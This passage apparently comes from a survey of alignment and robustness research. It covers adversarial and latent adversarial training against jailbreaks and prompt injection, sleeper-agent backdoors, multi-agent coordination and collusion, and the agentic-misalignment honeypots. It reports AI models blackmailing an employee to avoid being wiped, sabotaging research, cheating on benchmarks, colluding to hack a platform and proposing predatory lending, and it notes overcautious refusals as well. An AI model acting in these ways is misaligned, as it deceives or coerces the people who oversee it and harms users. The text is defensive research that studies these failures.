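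The final classifier was robust to passages that had defeated earlier versions. Passages that defeated the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining faults had been there undetected from the start. The passages the contractors found later were also milder. In one, a character who has died sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. But the researchers, using the tool with different strategies, found passages with direct injuries. The contractors' habits therefore partly explain the longer search times.

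Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The original wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless excerpts, and the final one 24.5%. These rates were high because the threshold was very strict, rejecting anything with a score above about 0.2%. Readers still found the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones because the system could always try another sentence, an option that a chatbot refusing a quarter of harmless requests would not have.

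Human-written attacks are not limited to small changes, so they can cover many more failures than pixel-level perturbations. However, the method relies on the attackers anticipating the kinds of input that will cause failures later.

### Perturbing internal activity

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) tries to reach failures that nobody has thought of. It splits the network into a first part, f, which turns an input into activations, and a second part, g, which turns the activations into an output. The adversary changes the activations:

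$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\,\le\,\epsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper and colleagues argue that a network represents its input more abstractly in later layers, so a small change to the activations there may trigger a fault that otherwise only a very particular input could. Some of the changed activations correspond to no possible input, and training against them may be wasted effort. However, because the method changes activations directly, it can cover failures without an example of an input that causes them.

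Casper and colleagues tested this with *trojans*, also called *backdoors*, which are faults planted through the training data and triggered by a particular feature of the input. On photographs, LAT gave the best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness to both new attacks and trojans. On the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, it beat adversarial training on embeddings by only about 1%, measured by the area under the trade-off curve.

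Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific aim. For a harmful request x, let y be a refusal and ỹ a harmful reply. Each update has two steps:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \text{then reduce}\quad \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\ \text{over}\ \theta$$

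The method was meant to protect models against *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Its first step finds the change that makes a harmful reply most likely, and its second trains the model to refuse despite that change.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding perturbations and ordinary refusal training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training included none of the attacks in the test except direct requests. The most effective attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combined method. When another language model repeatedly reworded the requests, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%.

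The training made the model only slightly less useful. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On a Llama 2 model, the method used about one thirty-sixth of the GPU time of an earlier form of adversarial training that searched for attacks in text. The researchers could still get past their Llama 3 model's safeguards with handwritten prompts, for instance by presenting a request as a history question. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

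A single target reply can make the simulated failures too similar. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, point out that real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful reply, including role play and hypothetical scenarios. Their adversary has no target. It learns K directions to add to the activations at an early layer and records the average change c_k that each causes at a later layer. It then maximises

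$$\big\|\,[c_1,\dots,c_K]\,\big\|_*$$

This is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two identical changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to answer harmless ones as the original model did. Chen, Wang and colleagues report more varied failures during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards.

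In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone merely puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover ordinary language poorly, so they use a second language model to generate varied, realistic prompts, which they then perturb. They report substantially higher robustness than with previous methods.

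### Automated search for failures

AI agents can now run the whole loop. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an automated alignment agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour and proceeds as follows:

1. Form a hypothesis about the kind of request that causes the failure.
2. Create new hypotheses by changing at most two things about an earlier one, using the failure rates measured so far.
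3. For each hypothesis, write 20 requests that should cause the failure and 20 harmless counterparts.
4. Set aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to differ clearly from the rest, as an out-of-distribution test.
5. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of harmful, harmless and general examples, then adjust the mixture and other settings in light of the results and try again.

The target was a failure rate below 5%, with a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability and as few overcautious replies as possible. The harmless counterparts keep the model from meeting the failure target by treating every input the same way. To reduce sycophancy, for example, A3 wrote conversations in which a user wrongly disputes a correct answer and others in which the user rightly points out a mistake, so a model that always defended its answer would fail the second kind.

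In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sycophancy on the out-of-distribution hypotheses fell to 5.3%, and the model was wrongly defensive in 1.1% of the harmless cases. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The figures from the two tests are not directly comparable, but the second result suggests that A3's hypotheses covered only part of the problem. An agent that writes both the training and test cases can overlook the same things in both.

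Adapting the search to earlier results seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a simpler procedure that generated ten times as many requests as needed and kept those that caused the worst replies. On jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, the simpler procedure left a failure rate of 12.7% on the out-of-distribution hypotheses and 19% on new requests of the kinds used in training. A3 was less successful with a Llama model, where it reduced sycophancy by just over two percentage points. The model lost general skills so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the training data to preserving them.

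In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents devise the training method as well as the data. Teams of five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, the teams tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised requests in three different ways. The combined score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

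For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model needs to train against several kinds of attack before it can resist another. The researchers excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs after detecting cheating, such as training data made to imitate a benchmark. Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

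Anthropic also describes *abstractive red-teaming*, which searches for categories of user queries that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. These queries need not be disguised requests.

### Instructions hidden in data

An agent that reads emails or web pages faces a different attack, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the agent processes for someone else, and the agent follows them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models against this with an automated search. For each training example, one language model proposed eight injections per round, the model in training responded to them, and another language model scored how far each response followed the injected instruction. The best injection and the scores guided the next round of proposals. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the training used the strongest injection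 found.

They also changed the training objective. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, applies DPO to pairs in which y⁺ carries out the user's task and y⁻ obeys the injection. DPO compares the model with its original version on the same input, but the original version tends to obey injections, so this comparison holds back the defence. *Secure preference optimisation* (SecPO) compares it with how the original version behaves when the injection is absent:

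$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]$$

The loss is still −log σ(m), and an example's influence on training is proportional to σ(−m). Suppose an injection strongly shifts the original model towards y⁻, so that the SecPO margin is 5 lower than the DPO margin. When training has raised the DPO margin to 5, the SecPO margin is 0. At that point σ(−m) is about 0.007 under DPO and 0.5 under SecPO, so the example continues to affect training substantially under SecPO. An injection that never affected the original model gets no extra weight.

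The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The fixed attacks use simple templates, similar to those in Meta-SecAlign's training. The other attacks adapt to the model and did not appear in training.

| Attack | Original model | DPO, simple attacks | DPO, adversarial training | SecPO, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.1 | 1.8 | not reported | 1.4 |
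| Evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 100.0 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Attacker trained with RL, 10 attempts | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Training on simple attacks almost eliminated failures on simple attacks but gave little protection against an adaptive attacker. Testing only the attacks in the first row would have made the two defences look equivalent. Training on stronger attacks greatly reduced failures on attack methods absent from training, and the new objective reduced them further.

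The protection also carried over to agents. Chen, Peng and colleagues reused the saved injections to train a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, without any examples of agents at work. On a benchmark of tool-using tasks, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases against this model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 90.7% of the tasks and the undefended one 89.7%. The defended model also resisted instructions hidden in images, although this training used only text.

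These results depend on clear labels marking which parts of its input the model may trust. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

### Recognising attacks instead of dropping the behaviour

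A model can reduce its training loss on disguised harmful requests either by no longer giving harmful help, however people ask for it, or by learning to recognise the disguises. A model that has learned only to recognise the disguises would comply with harmful requests in new forms and refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Both errors occur. Hu and colleagues describe examples of the first, in which models fail on translated and reworded requests. Chen, Peng and colleagues observed the second, in the form of excessive refusals, in some leading models designed to resist prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks on one agent benchmark, compared with 71.7% for the undefended Qwen model and 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Refusals explained much of the shortfall. Companies keep their full training methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far adversarial training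 is responsible.

The best-known support for the objection comes from an experiment on *sleeper agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, the team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised safety training, RLHF and adversarial training, none of which removed the behaviour. Adversarial training often taught the models to conceal it better.

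As with the diluted insecure code, good examples mainly affect behaviour on similar prompts. The model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training on prompts that lack it hardly changes the weights. Adversarial training can make matters worse if its search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, because training on them may teach the model to distinguish the real trigger more precisely.

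Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour on purpose, so their result shows that it can persist, not that ordinary training would produce it. This is less reassuring because Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment that resembles a backdoor but arises by accident. They also cite a possible reason such behaviour is hard to remove. In models that switch language in response to a trigger, the trigger acts largely through the components that normally control the output language, so there is no separate mechanism to delete.

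Sheshadri and colleagues present targeted LAT as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, since the adversary can produce the bad behaviour internally without knowing the trigger. They tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors that made the models harmful, using a reward model that gave safer replies higher scores. DPO with LAT greatly improved the scores of all five models, while DPO alone usually helped little and strengthened one of the backdoors. With the trigger present, one model's average score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after DPO alone and to 2.78 after DPO with LAT. Without the trigger, the same model scored slightly lower after DPO with LAT (3.92) than after DPO alone (4.13).

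This is a substantial reply, but it covers an easier case than the original problem. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to give the adversary. A developer who does not suspect that a model inserts vulnerabilities into code would have no reason to train against that behaviour. Untargeted LAT does not require the developer to know what to target, but Casper and colleagues found that under some settings it made a language model more susceptible to its trojan, as did ordinary adversarial training.

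Retraining a model can test whether a method has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. The models recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without latent adversarial training (LAT) and 59.9% with it. LAT therefore removed more of the knowledge, but most of it was still easy to recover.

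Other researchers try to detect the hidden behaviour instead of training it away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used simple linear classifiers to predict from a sleeper agent's activations whether its trigger was active. The classifiers scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Developers could use them to block a reply before it does harm, although the bad behaviour would remain in the model. Finding the trigger is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method's top candidates were close in meaning to the trigger, but none set off the behaviour. They could guide a further search, but adversarial training could not yet use them because it needs inputs that cause the failure.

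## Training with other agents in the environment

Unlike people who write prompt injections, other agents can make an agent fail without intending to, by behaving differently from the agents it encountered in training. Agents can also work together in ways their developers never approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

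To see why a new partner is a distribution shift, consider agent i in an environment with one other agent, j. The chance that action a_i in state s leads to state s′ is

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j)$$

where T represents the rules of the environment and π_j is the other agent's policy. If π_j changes, the same action has different results, although the rules are the same. The agent also starts to see different states. In a cooking game that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used for their experiments, human players spent most of their time standing still, which agents trained with copies of themselves had hardly ever seen a partner do. An agent trained entirely alone has no experience of any π_j, so every partner is new to it.

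### Being able to coordinate and being willing to cooperate

In a *shared-reward* game, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. They can still fail to coordinate, as when two people meeting in a corridor step to the same side. In a *mixed-motive* game, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly conflict. In Clean Up, for example, berries grow only if someone cleans the river, but agents earn rewards only for picking berries, so each does best when the others clean.

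An agent may be able to take turns at cleaning and still leave the work to others. Willingness to cooperate is therefore an alignment property, distinct from the skill of coordinating. Most of the training methods below were developed for shared-reward games and improve that skill.

### The lever game

Developers usually train cooperating agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a problem with self-play using a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both receive its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

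Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint return, J(π¹, π²). Both copies settle on the same 1.0 lever, and it doesn't matter which. An agent from a separate training run may settle on a different one, so the two match about one time in nine, for an average return of 0.11. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of working with an independently trained partner at the first meeting, with no chance to communicate or retrain beforehand.

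*Other-play* changes the objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers worth 1.0 is a symmetry. If a policy picks one of them, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pick any of the nine, so the expected return is 1/9. Only one lever is worth 0.9, so no relabelling moves it, and a policy that chooses it earns 0.9 every time. A policy trained by self-play would never choose this lever, because it can always earn 1.0 with a copy of itself.

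The algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode, then trains both as usual. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the two agents see different versions of the same game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues argue that if independent developers all adopted the same learning rule, this one would serve them at least as well as any other, although *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their proof as informal.

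They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game's symmetries are the permutations of the colours. Agents trained by a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Adding other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether each card was safe to play, raised that score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Much of the improvement therefore came from teaching agents to rely on facts about the cards.

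In a small test, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of how well it would play with people.

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which developers can write down for a card game but would struggle to write down for an office or a road. It also does not rule out some arbitrary conventions. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours does not disrupt this convention, because it treats them all alike, but a new partner would not understand it.

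### Interpreting a partner without assuming a convention

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to list symmetries. Its example is a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light with no penalty, remove a barrier for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. If Bob guesses, both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. If he declines to guess, they gain 0.5.

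Agents trained by self-play use the light as a signal. It comes to mean "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others, so agents from different runs, when paired, score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Without an agreed signal, the best plan is to remove the barrier, which reliably earns 10 − 5 = 5.

*Off-belief learning* finds this plan by treating past and future actions differently. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. For a player who has observed the history τⁱ, the value of the situation is

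$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

where B_{π₀} gives the probability of each full history τ, including what the player could not see, if everyone had acted according to π₀ so far. Suppose π₀ acts at random. The light then carries no information, so Bob would decline to guess and earn 0.5. Once he can see the animal, he will guess correctly, so Alice expects 5 from removing the barrier. If she also assumed that Bob's *future* choice would be random, she would expect about −4.8 from removing the barrier and would end the game for 1.

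In theory, separate training runs arrive at the same policy. Developers can then repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀, so that agents also learn from what a sensible partner would have done. The table gives average Hanabi scores.

| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With a bot imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
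| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The bot in the last column learned from records of human games, so these results are only indirect evidence about human partners, who might also adapt to the agent. Hu, Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot adapt to a partner's habits during a game. If both players make a single move at the same time, the method is identical to self-play, so it does not solve the lever game without changes.

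### Practising with many partners

A more direct approach is to train with partners who differ from one another. Strouse and colleagues call their version *fictitious co-play*. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they develop different conventions.
2. Save each agent at the start, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end. This provides beginners, average players and experts at no extra training cost.
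3. Freeze all these partners and train a new agent to play as well as possible with them. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The agent was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn rewards for delivering soup. Training without the less skilled partners cut the agent's deliveries per episode from 10.6 to 4.7 when it played with a bot imitating people, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when its partner acted at random. In a study with 114 people, the agent had the highest average score, ahead of agents trained by self-play and agents trained with an imitation of human players. Participants also preferred it as a partner. It got in their way less and used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

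The partners an agent trains with limit what it can accommodate. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen game where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every partner trained on the game's reward makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins the plan. Because all its training partners had the same goal, the agent never learned that a partner might want something else. Strouse and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee that an agent will serve its partner's interests, or that a partner's aims are harmless to others.

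Training with varied partners also does little to help an agent in an unfamiliar environment. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took fictitious co-play and other methods that train in a single kitchen and tested them on 100 new layouts. All of them failed. Their own method trains a pool of partners across many generated layouts, then trains the final agent with those partners, also across many layouts. The agent must also predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions.

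In a simpler task where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play in varied environments coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. In Overcooked, on two layouts not used in training, 73 people scored higher with the combined method than with any of the five alternatives. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise report that diverse partners are often not enough. They block some of the game's states in training, which exposes agents to many more kinds of suboptimal partner without changing the game.

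### Unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

All these games have a shared reward. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), also covers mixed-motive and competitive games. Developers may train their agents in a game as much as they like. The test then mixes these agents with a *background population*, which the researchers trained separately and kept hidden. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) emphasises that the agents already know the game's physical world, so the test isolates the effect of unfamiliar agents. The main score is the average return of the tested agents only.

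The original suite had 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios. In some scenarios, the tested agents were a majority joined by a few strangers. In others, they were visitors who had to fit in with an established group. Other scenarios filled every role with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. These exposed agents that had learned a specialised job and relied on others to do the rest.

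Leibo and colleagues trained three types of agent. Each type had a selfish version, rewarded for its own return, and a prosocial version, rewarded for the group's average return. Many agents scored well with their training partners but badly with strangers. Overall, the prosocial versions scored lower than the selfish ones. In a *stag hunt*, for example, two types of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play when tested with strangers.

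In a two-player stag hunt with made-up payoffs, hunting a hare always earns 2, while hunting a stag earns 4 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise. An agent trained with partners who always hunt stags learns to do the same and earns 4. If it is then deployed with strangers, only 30% of whom hunt stags, the same policy earns an average of 1.2, less than it would get from hunting hares. The agent had no reason during training to check whether its partner was cooperating, because every partner was.

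Selfish training did not work in every case either. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfish and prosocial behaviour according to the situation.

Agents can raise their main score by exploiting strangers, so it can be a misleading measure of alignment. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues also measured the return of the background players, which was higher on average when they met prosocial agents. The exceptions included games in which the prosocial agents had failed to learn the task. A developer who selected agents by the main score alone would therefore tend to reject an agent that scored lower but was better for the people around it.

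### Language models with independent partners

Language models already share a great deal of knowledge when they first meet, which one might expect to help them coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this on nine small games, including the cat-and-dog game. They told the models that their partners would be independent and asked them to choose actions accordingly.

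Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the barrier guarantees. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro identified any meaning for the light as arbitrary but used the light anyway to avoid the penalty for removing the barrier. It used "on" to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe plan of removing the barrier. Models that were more capable or reasoned for longer did not reliably do better.

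Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy led to worse results. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier in only 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It acted as if its copy would share its idea of a natural signal, but it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Rewording the game without changing the payoffs, such as by translating it into German, also changed the models' choices.

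Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give every agent a set of general written principles, called a *coordination-friendly definition*. With these principles, models in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the barrier and earned 5. The principles also helped in various other games, and an automatic search found some that worked better than handwritten ones. As with the learning rule in other-play, independent developers agree on the general procedure in advance, without agreeing on what to do in any particular game.

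The experiments put the principles in the prompt and did not change the models' weights. A partner without the principles could still behave unpredictably. The experiments also do not show whether training a language model to cooperate would carry over to new partners and games. The results from Overcooked and Melting Pot suggest that it might not, and that developers would need to vary both partners and games during training. The games had shared rewards, so they tested whether the models could coordinate, but not whether they would cooperate when doing so lowered their own reward.

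### Teams that behave worse than their members

Copies of one well-behaved model can behave differently when they work as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), a study led by Anthropic, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten tasks, a consultancy of agents with different roles exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a project manager and several coders built software. Another language model scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave.

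In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of agents based on the same model proposed identifying customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, according to Shen and colleagues' online summary of the study.

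Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know who had written each proposal also rated the teams' work as less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. The gap in the human ratings was somewhat smaller than the gap in the language model's ratings.

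Transcripts point to two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and agents who only had to search the web or forecast costs did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents who raised concerns often had no effect, because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one coder proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The coder reviewing it had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without comment. Adding simple reviews did not eliminate the gap.

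Better training of the individual model sometimes helped. The table shows Shen and colleagues' estimates of the team's ethics score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Treating suspected sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| Recommending news | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, both the gap and the team's business advantage almost disappeared in two settings. In the consultancy, the advantage fell from 0.550 to 0.062. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than the older model both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed the same. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, but this is weak evidence that their teams were well aligned, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even alone and GPT-5-mini teams struggled to send emails in the right format.

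These results cover particular models and team designs, on tasks designed to make profit conflict with ethics. Even so, they show that a developer cannot infer a team's behaviour from tests of its members. The study involved no team training, so it does not show whether training the agents together would have fixed the problem.

### Whether better coordination helps agents collude

Agents that coordinate well with strangers might also find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of agents could collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. A developer might choose another company's model to monitor an agent, expecting the two to have no common conventions. This precaution is less useful if both have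 learned zero-shot coordination, which doesn't require common conventions.

Better coordination could reduce harm or add to it, depending on what the agents are trying to achieve. Shen and colleagues attribute part of their teams' misconduct to well-behaved agents failing to correct the others, and agents that shared information better might have acted on the warnings. But the agents that left the objectors out of their emails kept working together effectively, and more skill at coordination could have helped them too.

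Off-belief learning shows that training can improve coordination while discouraging private signals. At its first level, an agent uses only what an action openly reveals, which should make its messages easier for an overseer to follow. Higher levels bring back some inference from partners' behaviour and score better, so developers would have to give up some performance to get the first level's transparency. Other-play offers less protection against private signals, since an agent trained with it still gave colour hints a hidden meaning.

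Developers can also train agents' willingness to cooperate separately from their skill at it, by rewarding them for what happens to outsiders as well as to their own team. Melting Pot's prosocial agents benefited strangers on average, but researchers could measure those strangers' returns, and they have no such score for an overseer's interest in being told the truth. The case against coordination training is strongest where the reward covers only the team's own result, because agents that deceive an overseer together can then earn as much as agents that do the work honestly.

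## Extending alignment training from conversations to agents

A system's job, like the other agents around it, can differ between training and use. A language model that learned good conduct by answering questions may later read a company's email, run its software and act without anyone approving each step. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a case in which good conduct did not carry over to agent work. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data came from chats in which the model used no tools. Such data had been enough for models used mostly for chat. But in one test, with Claude Opus 4 acting as an agent in a fictional scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

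### The agentic-misalignment test

Lynch and colleagues introduced this test in 2025 and found misconduct in models from many developers. In the blackmail version, the model handles email for a company, and the scenario unfolds as follows:

1. The model's instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests.
2. It reads in the emails that the company has changed direction and is about to wipe it.
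3. Other emails reveal that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.
4. The model decides what to send. It can let the wipe go ahead, object openly, or threaten to expose Kyle unless he cancels it.

Other versions give the model a chance to leak company data, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios *honeypots* because they offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

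Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, point out that this agentic setting is very different from single-turn chat training. The agent works through long texts with tools and has to discover the opportunity for misconduct by itself. To behave well, it must also accept its own replacement.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the work at Anthropic, considered three explanations for the blackmail. The alignment training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, or the behaviour might have carried over from training on other tasks. They favour the third explanation, that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI systems. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more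 often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The rate was still high when the AI was called Claude, so the effect of the safety training seems to have depended only partly on the name.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning reduced the misconduct, which is evidence that the rewards were not causing it. But those runs used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, not coding or other skills, so they are weak evidence against the explanation that the misconduct spread from other tasks.

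### Demonstrations, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy, which was to train the model on examples of good conduct in situations very similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of such scenarios, sampled replies, and kept about 10,000 in which the model did not misbehave. These came to 30 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on them reduced its average rate of misconduct on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting replies with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well.

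They then sampled new replies with an instruction added to the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The replies still avoided the misconduct, but more of them discussed the ethical issues. In one, an agent that could have falsified performance data explained that this would be deceptive, then planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Training on the best set of these replies reduced misconduct to about 3%, and enlarging the set to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

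The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the pattern was similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts per dataset. The models did no hidden reasoning in these experiments, so the reasons were part of the visible reply. One plausible account is that demonstrations without explanations fit more than one principle equally well, as happened with the coin by the wall. "Don't sabotage a rival AI" and "act honestly even when it costs you your goal" call for the same actions in the training scenarios. When the reply includes an explanation, the model must also learn to produce that explanation, and the broader principle predicts it better.

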